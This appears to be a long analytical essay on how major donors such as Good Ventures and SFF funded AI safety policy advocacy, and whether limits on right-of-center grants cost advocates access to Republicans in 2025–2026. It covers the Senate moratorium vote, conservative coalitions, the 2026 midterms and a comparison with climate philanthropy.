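| FAI | Moskovitz, through SFF | $785,000 | September |
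| FAI | Tallinn, through SFF | $254,000 | September |
| Institute for Family Studies | Tallinn, through SFF | $295,000 | September |
| Defending Our Values PAC (backs Republicans) | Public First PAC | $300,000 | January–March |
| Defending Our Values PAC | A few Anthropic and Adobe employees | $1,000 to $100,000 each | January–March |
| Campaign for Republican supporters of AI safeguards | Public First Action | $15 million | July |

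The figures for Defending Our Values come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The bipartisan committee sent its Democratic counterpart $740,000 in the same period, more than twice what it sent the Republican one. The $15 million campaign opened with more than $7 million in ads featuring four Republican members of Congress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

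FAI's combined $1,039,000 is slightly more than the two grants it had received from Open Philanthropy. The new money is for general support, so FAI may spend some of it on other subjects. Moskovitz gave nothing to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that works on marriage and children, but he also gave nothing to several well-known nonpartisan groups on SFF's list, so the lack of a grant is weak evidence about his politics.

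Muehlhauser's upper figure was therefore realistic by 2026, but the evidence that it was realistic in 2024 is much weaker. Public First Action did not exist yet, and many of its donors gave in response to the industry's super PACs, which began only in August 2025. Muehlhauser wrote in 2024 that his team had consistently found funding for right-of-center work, but he did not name the groups or the donors.

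Most of the 2026 money would also have been little use to a conservative founder in 2024. Public First Action's $15 million is mainly for its own campaign, which includes advertisements praising a senator but doesn't fund analysts at a new think tank. SFF's grants to FAI and the Institute for Family Studies, which total about $1.3 million, are closer to what Muehlhauser described.

It is less clear who funds Humans First, a conservative-led group that released an "America First AI Policy" platform in October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* links the group's origins to effective altruism. The article also repeats a claim by the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, that the effective altruism movement had put $5.9 billion over six years into left-of-center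 causes, grantmaking and lobbying, and had hired Republican lobbyists as cover.

That total can't be a measure of spending on AI policy, because Manifund's grant database has found only about $3.5 billion for all AI safety work since 2007. The database surely misses some grants, but the larger total must include a great deal of unrelated giving. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* more harshly accuses AI safety advocates of building a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right. Both articles show that changing donors may help little, since critics can look for effective altruists anywhere in a conservative group's history.

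Nonpartisan groups that work with Republicans face the same scrutiny. Encode and the Secure AI Project spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska in early 2026. Encode has received money linked to the liberal billionaire Pierre Omidyar, and the Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) pointed out that two former Open Philanthropy employees held senior posts at the Secure AI Project, so critics could connect the group to Moskovitz without finding a grant from him.

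### Did Good Ventures supply 95% of the money?

How much a refusal matters depends on how much other money exists. Habryka put Good Ventures' share of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced at 95%. Muehlhauser disputed that figure by pointing to a fund that pooled money from several donors.

Habryka estimated that the other donors in this fund were contributing about $20 million a year. He gave Open Philanthropy credit for half of that, because other people had helped create the fund and the donors might have given some of the money anyway. The remaining $10 million was under 2% of the total, since Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year. He thought it would take about three projects of this size to bring Good Ventures' share down to 95%.

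The disagreement is largely about how much credit to give. If G is Good Ventures' giving, D is other donors' giving and c is the fraction of D that Open Philanthropy caused, then

Good Ventures' share = G / (G + c × D)

Based on Open Philanthropy's estimate for 2024, Good Ventures' share is 85% if Open Philanthropy gets full credit (c = 1). If it gets half credit, the share is about 92%, just above the 90% in Habryka's proposed bet. The share would reach his original 95% only if Open Philanthropy deserved less than about 30% of the credit. Habryka may therefore have been nearly right about how much of the money depended on Good Ventures.

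The share was probably lower in AI governance, as Habryka allowed, because Muehlhauser's team sent some projects to other donors. But a lower share doesn't show that those donors filled the gap. Suppose Good Ventures gives $8 million of a field's $10 million, then withdraws $4 million. Its share falls from 80% to 67%, and the field's funding looks more diverse, even if other donors give no more than before. To tell how much of the money other donors replaced, we would need the dollar amounts before and after, which Coefficient Giving has not published for right-of-center work.

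### More donors and less control

More donors would share the burden of defending grants, as Moskovitz hoped, but they would also make it harder to stop a grant that embarrassed them all. A single dominant donor can stop a harmful project by refusing to fund it, but when there are many donors, the project can go ahead if just one of them is willing to pay for it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

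As a hypothetical example, suppose each donor has a 10% chance of mistakenly funding a project that would embarrass the field, and a 30% chance of recognizing the value of a strange but excellent project and funding it. If five donors decide independently, the chance that at least one provides funding rises to 41% (1 − 0.9^5) for the embarrassing project and 83% (1 − 0.7^5) for the excellent one. Whether the field should want more donors depends on how much harm the embarrassing project would do compared with the good the excellent one would do.

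Real donors don't decide independently, as CAIP's refusals showed. This reduces the risk of a reckless grant, but it also means that an unusual applicant may have little more chance of getting funded by applying to eight donors than by applying to one.

SFF has tried to regain some control without giving anyone a veto. In 2026, it asked nine outside organizations for opinions on which of 30 to 35 disputed AI safety grants might do more harm than good. It named four of the organizations, including FAI, a right-of-center think tank. SFF said the panel's opinions were not binding and that its earlier messages had wrongly suggested they were.

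Even with the panel in place, SFF withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth on October 3, 2026, three days after announcing the year's grants. It cited public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Tallinn and Moskovitz would not pay the rest of the grant, but Wentworth had already received a speculation grant.

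## Whether advocates lost access to Republicans and conservatives

A new donor can replace a withdrawn grant within months, but access to a political party takes years to build and is much harder to measure. If funders' caution had cut AI safety advocates off from the right, they would meet with few Republican offices, employ few people who had worked for Republicans, and have hardly any conservative allies or Republican sponsors for their bills. They would also have had no trusted contacts in January 2025, when Republicans took over the White House and the Senate while keeping the House of Representatives.

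Nobody appears to have published figures that would show whether advocates lost access to Republicans and conservatives. CAIP's total of 406 meetings covers offices of both parties, and few Republican staffers seem to have said publicly which advocates they listen to. Most of the available evidence concerns allies, sponsors and votes.

Advocates also had few existing relationships that Good Ventures' limits on right-of-center grants could damage. Wasil found in 2023 that the field had hardly any contact with congressional staff of either party. The main exception was Horizon, which had fellows in the offices of two Republican senators. If the limits did harm, it was mostly by stopping new relationships from forming.

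### A field with few Republicans in it

People on both sides agree that the field leaned left. Muehlhauser had acknowledged it, and Fortune (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allies of the left and were angry about losing influence. Krishnan was defending the administration's policy, so his claim that they were angry is weak evidence. But his view of them as allies of the left matters because he worked in the White House that advocates needed to reach.

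Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left. The survey covers the whole movement, including people who work on malaria and farm animals, so it is weak evidence about the staff of policy groups. A lobbying team also needs only a few people with the right background. CAIP had ten employees, some of whom had worked for Republicans.

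CAIP may have prompted a Republican, Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, to question the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments. CAIP had earlier endorsed Kean and another congressional candidate, both of whom promised to make AI safety a priority. Williams thought Kean's letter to the companies echoed CAIP's survey of candidates, but similar wording is weak evidence of influence, and Williams had worked for CAIP. Still, a small group that talked openly about extinction, and had no money from Good Ventures, had endorsed a Republican who went on to question AI companies about security.

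Other safety groups have often partnered with groups on the left. Encode describes a petition that urged Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, not to cosponsor a federal ban on state AI laws. Encode and ARI supported it together with the progressive groups Demand Progress, Public Citizen and a local chapter of Indivisible. These are sensible partners for pressuring a Democrat, but a Republican staffer who looked them up would probably reach the same conclusion as Krishnan.

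### Attacks on AI safety as an EA project

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, has done the most to popularize the idea that effective altruists are behind the demand for AI regulation. A November 2025 article in Fortune traced his case to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who has documented hundreds of groups that favor strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI. She argues that much of their money comes from a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried, who have together given more than $1 billion. She called Open Philanthropy by far the largest funder. Open Philanthropy rejected the suggestion that it was spreading science-fiction stories of doom.

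In March 2026, Sacks wrote on X that President Biden's AI officials had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative outlet.

The attacks intensified in September 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development. Scribner (2026) collected that week's examples in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Trump called the danger a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

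More grants to conservatives would not have changed the facts these critics relied on most, which were that Moskovitz was a leading Democratic donor, that former Biden officials had joined Anthropic, and that Bankman-Fried was a famous effective altruist. Nearly four years after FTX collapsed, Strom (2026) was still using Bankman-Fried against AI safety in an article on the conservative site HotAir, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*.

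Krishnan's complaint is different because it concerns whom the advocates had worked with. A few respected conservative grantees could have rebutted it in person, much as Coefficient Giving could tell Fox News about the American Conservative Union grants. But critics have also used grants to conservatives as evidence of a plot. The Bull Moose Project described the movement's Republican lobbyists as cover, and Dossier accused the movement of infiltrating the right. Avoiding right-of-center groups probably made the complaint a little easier for undecided Republicans to believe, but is unlikely to have mattered much to the officials who made it.

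Those officials had other reasons to oppose AI safety advocates. According to Forlini, the administration feared losing ground to China and thought a slowdown could sink the stock market. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, describes an unlikely but durable alliance between Silicon Valley and Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. Some people in that alliance also have money at stake. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of a pro-AI political group were senior executives at the investment firm Sacks founded. A few million dollars for conservative think tanks seems unlikely to have outweighed these reasons.

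The campaign against EA doesn't seem to have reassured the public about AI either. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and thinks hostility to AI grew after the attacks began. Warnings from AI executives that same month may explain much of the increase in hostility.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

The best evidence that advocates could still reach Republicans comes from the summer of 2025. The House had passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, within a day of the newsletter Transformer writing on June 30 that the AI safety field "keeps losing every single major policy fight". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* credits the amendment that removed it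 to Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee.

The result was less certain than the margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, and according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, four of their senators, including Blackburn, had openly opposed the ban from the beginning. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side joined them, they had 51 votes, just enough to remove it. Without Blackburn they had 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. So when she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, the ban probably had the votes to survive. PBS reported that Cruz later said it could have "passed easily" if she had kept to the deal. But the conservative activist Mike Davis insisted that night that more Republicans were ready to defect, so the Senate might have removed the ban even without her vote.

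Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* explains how she changed her mind. Under the compromise, the ban would have lasted five years and exempted laws on child safety and the use of artists' likenesses, the issues she cared about. That same night, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work as she intended. Advocacy groups sent it to the Senate leadership the next day. Meanwhile, Davis and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*, were reportedly calling her office. She withdrew late on Monday. The fight had been close, but once Cruz saw that he was losing, he endorsed the amendment, and it passed 99 to 1.

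Transformer credits LawAI, Encode and ARI with building the coalition and suggests Blackburn might not have switched without them. ARI had received a large grant from Good Ventures, so at least some of the donors' money helped win over a Republican senator, even if Bannon and Davis made the calls.

But most opponents on the right had their own reasons and did not need AI safety groups to prompt them. Woolf interviewed several of the people involved for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected because the ban would have undone a child protection law that the legislature had just passed. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors defended their states' power to protect citizens. Senator Rand Paul wanted states to be free to experiment, according to Reason.

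The Markup (2025) reported that opponents outside government included the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Cantwell's office also counted 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation among the opponents, according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Cruz blamed China, California's governor and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention the many Republicans who had opposed him.

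The religious objections are older than this fight. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that evangelicals believe God gave people a special place that nothing should supersede. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called it blasphemous to try to build a mind greater than the human one. Salon (2025) reported that Bannon was warning about an AI apocalypse weeks before the vote. His organization did not depend on AI safety donors, but some of his ideas came from the same source as theirs. He quoted the heads of AI companies, and he feared that an AI could improve itself until nobody controlled it, which Yudkowsky had been writing about for decades.

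An article in Transformer argued that the vote probably meant little for AI safety as such. Blackburn had been willing to accept the ban as long as it exempted protections for children and artists, so the article suggested that a ban covering only rules against extreme risks would probably have passed. It called the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry. This seems right about Blackburn. It also means that safety groups' access is limited, since they can win over Republicans when more influential conservatives already want the same thing.

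### What Republicans have done since

Supporters of the ban on state AI laws tried again in late 2025 through the annual defense bill. UnHerd (2025) lists Bannon, Paul, Sanders, Senator Josh Hawley and Florida governor Ron DeSantis among the opponents. Republicans in Congress dropped the measure although Trump had demanded it. ARI credited the defeat to state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump turned to an executive order instead.

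Conservatives then began to ask for rules of their own. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. The meeting led to a statement of principles in March that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Both Bannon and Susan Rice, a senior official under Obama and Biden, supported it, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026). In this case an AI safety organization clearly started the process, though not one that had to worry about Good Ventures' limits.

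In May, more than 60 of Trump's allies sent him a letter asking him to require testing and government approval for the most powerful AI models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) lists Bannon, Steinhauser and the activist Amy Kremer among the signers. The letter compared such models to nuclear systems and warned about bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. It weakens Transformer's view that the right cares mainly about other things, at least for 2026. Humans First, the conservative-led group whose origins the Washington Examiner has linked to effective altruism, organized the letter.

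Four days after Axios published the letter, Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had talked Trump out of signing an executive order on AI that many in Washington had considered certain. Fortune also noted that most Republicans were afraid of what AI would do to jobs, and that some Christians considered it a "false god". So the advocates' conservative allies had a large audience in their party but less influence over the president than a few billionaires did. Trump issued a milder order in June, which Lawfare later described as calling for a voluntary framework and disclaiming any licensing requirement.

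Republicans also sponsored or negotiated several AI proposals in Congress. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan, the target of the petition, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

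Hawley's interest goes back at least to 2023, when he and Blumenthal proposed licensing advanced AI. Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow at the time, but it isn't known whether the fellow influenced the proposal or Hawley. Although these bills had sponsors, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that agreement was still distant because Trump opposed regulation, and none of the bills appears to have become law by early December.

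| Event | Who took part on the right | Part played by AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Senate removes the ban on state laws, July 2025 | Blackburn, Hawley, Paul, 17 governors, Bannon, Davis | Substantial: legal analysis and coalition building, partly by a Good Ventures grantee |
| Congress leaves the ban out of the defense bill, late 2025 | Hawley, Paul, DeSantis, Sanders, Bannon | ARI was among the opponents, its influence is unclear |
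| Statement against superintelligence, March 2026 | Bannon, church leaders, MAGA media figures | The Future of Life Institute convened the meeting |
| Letter asking Trump for mandatory testing, May 2026 | More than 60 Trump allies | Humans First organized it, its links to EA are disputed |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Obernolte | A safety group criticized the draft |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2026 | Hawley | Unknown |

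By 2026, advocates of AI safety had prominent conservative allies and at least one Republican senator who would sponsor strict rules. Good Ventures' money clearly helped only in gaining the conservative allies. Advocates had much less access to the administration. Some officials supported testing the most powerful models, according to Axios, but even they had backed away from requiring government approval.

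### The 2026 elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to voters' anger about AI data centers, and reports that the well-funded groups supporting faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First, a network that Anthropic helped fund, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

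Public First had a strong incentive to describe the outcome this way because it had spent heavily to produce it. Voters who dislike a data center near their town may not care about AI escaping human control. Sledge found before the election that the super PACs were already changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. This may be a better sign that Republicans can now criticize the AI industry without much political risk.

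The result makes Democratic contacts more useful from January 2027, when the new Congress meets. Democrats will be able to hold hearings and write bills by themselves, but they will still need Republicans to enact laws. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

### What the donors may have gained

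A defender of Good Ventures could argue that its caution preserved Moskovitz's influence with Democrats, who held the White House until January 2025. He might have lost that influence by building up conservative organizations. The defender could add that avoiding controversial grantees gave hostile journalists fewer stories to write.

AI safety groups had good access to the Biden administration, but most of it came from earlier spending. Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University. The university kept paying one of the center's directors after he joined the government, which reimbursed his salary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Good Ventures also funded the American Conservative Union in those years,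 and this doesn't seem to have put Democrats off. The donors may have thought that conservative work on AI would bother Democrats more, or that an election year was riskier, but no Democratic official appears to have said so publicly.

Caution has not earned much goodwill further left. In the liberal magazine The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. The magazine tagged the article with Yudkowsky, Bankman-Fried and the conservative investor Peter Thiel, so two years of distance from the rationalists had not stopped its editors from associating the two communities. The progressive groups' signatures on the Massachusetts petition are better evidence of good standing on the left, but those groups were working with ARI and Encode toward a shared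 goal and may have known or cared little about Good Ventures' other grants.

Critics had plenty of material in any case. Wang (2026) accused a network of political committees, charities, researchers and advocacy groups of planning the call for an AI slowdown in advance. The article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, appeared that October in The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper. As with FTX, a donor gains little by turning down a single grantee when critics treat the whole movement as one organization.

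The LessWrong commenter who had suggested counting Republican staff called this a "lose-lose" outcome in 2024. The commenter thought that Open Philanthropy had a poor reputation among many journalists and policy people despite its efforts to avoid bad publicity. They blamed this partly on propaganda and partly on fair criticism of its left-leaning image, its dependence on one billionaire and its reluctance to talk openly. If so, some of Open Philanthropy's caution made its reputation worse.

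This can't show that caution achieved nothing, because nobody knows what journalists would otherwise have written. The officials who attacked EA in September 2026 mostly talked about doom, ideology and the military, and they do not seem to have mentioned the speakers at Manifest. Perhaps dropping the rationalists had removed that subject from the AI policy debate. Or perhaps the critics didn't need it, since Forlini reports that social media users were already circulating effective altruists' views on open borders and gender.

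The limit on right-of-center grants had a narrower purpose. At most, it protected the donors from criticism by Democrats, but the most powerful critics in 2025 and 2026 were Republicans in office. The limit may seem more worthwhile after the Democratic victories of November 2026, but Good Ventures had already loosened it by then.

### How climate donors treated conservatives

Climate philanthropy offers a longer record of what happens when donors mostly ignore one party. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, compiled data on 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, that 19 large foundations made for climate and energy work in the United States between 2011 and 2015. Ten of the grants, worth $1,155,000 in total, or about 0.2% of the money, paid mainly for engaging conservatives and Republicans. Open Philanthropy's two grants to FAI came to almost as much as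 those ten combined.

Nisbet sorted each grant by its main purpose, so this figure omits any outreach to conservatives inside larger projects. It also omits some years for some foundations and one large funder that published too little. Even if the true amount were four times as large, it would still be under 1%, and a later analysis also put the share under 1%, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The same foundations gave almost nine times as much, $10.3 million, to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a centrist think tank. Like Good Ventures with Horizon, they were more comfortable paying for contact with both parties than for conservatives who would argue with other conservatives.

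Nisbet's review of earlier research suggests that money was only part of the problem. Climate donors had concentrated on renewable energy and a price on carbon. Some analysts thought environmentalists deepened the partisan divide by ignoring or opposing nuclear power and carbon capture, which many conservatives supported. Libertarian foundations had also given free-market and conservative groups more than $550 million in the 2000s to oppose most kinds of regulation. Those groups helped defeat the main climate bill in 2010, before any of the grants Nisbet counted. In a later essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he complained that insularity had given some climate funders a "bunker mentality" that made them hostile to legitimate criticism.

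Ten grants averaging $115,500 could hardly have changed a party, and it is hard to find a major law that resulted from them. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, with almost $370 billion for climate and energy, without any Republican votes. Three years later, Republicans cut back many of its clean energy tax credits in the same budget bill from which the Senate removed the AI ban. Supporters of conservative climate groups blame such reversals on relying on one party. In separate articles in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, one group of supporters called these organizations the best opportunity available to climate donors, and another advocate complained that philanthropists had relied entirely on Democrats and left their allies on the right without protection. These advocates hope to receive or direct this money, so they can be expected to think highly of it.

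Grist's *We know what the Kochs want. What about major foundations?* argues that more money probably wouldn't have helped. It points out that Republican voters tend to remove politicians who compromise with Democrats on climate, and quotes the conservative environmentalist Benji Backer's estimate that just mentioning climate change loses 80% of conservatives. If those voters don't change their minds, a well-funded think tank can't protect a senator who compromises.

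Republican politicians who want AI rules face less of this problem, because most of their voters are already worried. This makes conservative outreach on AI more promising than it was on climate. It also makes the outreach less dependent on any particular donor, since conservatives such as Bannon and Paxton got involved without one.

### Three ways it might have gone

If Good Ventures had funded right-of-center AI policy groups without limits from mid-2023, at $5 million a year, it would have spent about $7.5 million by January 2025. CAIP held its 406 meetings for roughly $2 million, or about $5,000 each. At that price, $7.5 million would have paid for some 1,500 meetings, or between five and six for each of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress. But Muehlhauser's team was finding few proposals it liked. If it had found good recipients for only a third of the money, there would have been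 about 500 meetings, or fewer than two per Republican.

The meetings would have mattered less than the people who held them. A dozen conservatives who had worked on AI safety for 18 months would have been available when the new administration was hiring, and one or two might have got jobs there. Their best chance to make a difference would have been in May 2026, when the White House was considering stricter rules and Trump changed his mind at the last moment. Even then, they would have been competing with billionaires for his attention. They could not have prevented his alliance with Silicon Valley or the attacks that followed the executives' call for a slowdown. The 2025 Senate vote would have had the same result, though it might have been less in doubt beforehand.

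If the same money had arrived in early 2025, it would have missed the transition and probably the Senate vote too. New groups need time to hire people and become known, and CAIP held most of its meetings in its second year. The new organizations would have been most useful from 2026 on, when Congress was drafting bills and conservatives were organizing letters. Recruiting would have been easier, because Republican power had given everyone a reason to work with the right, but the groups would also have looked more opportunistic. A conservative group that appeared just after the election, funded by a Democratic billionaire, would have been an easy target for Dossier, and Krishnan could have taken it as confirmation that the AI safety lobby was trying to regain its lost influence. Good Ventures' actual decision in October 2025 to consider more of this work resembles a later, smaller version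 of this case.

If Good Ventures had never loosened its limits, probably very little would have been different by December 2026, since the looser limits have led to no publicly known grant from Good Ventures. Bannon, Hawley and the Republican governors would have acted as they did, and the Future of Life Institute and Public First had other sources of money. FAI might not have received the $785,000 that Moskovitz gave it through SFF if he had applied the same limits to his giving there, but Tallinn and the Packard Foundation were funding it too.
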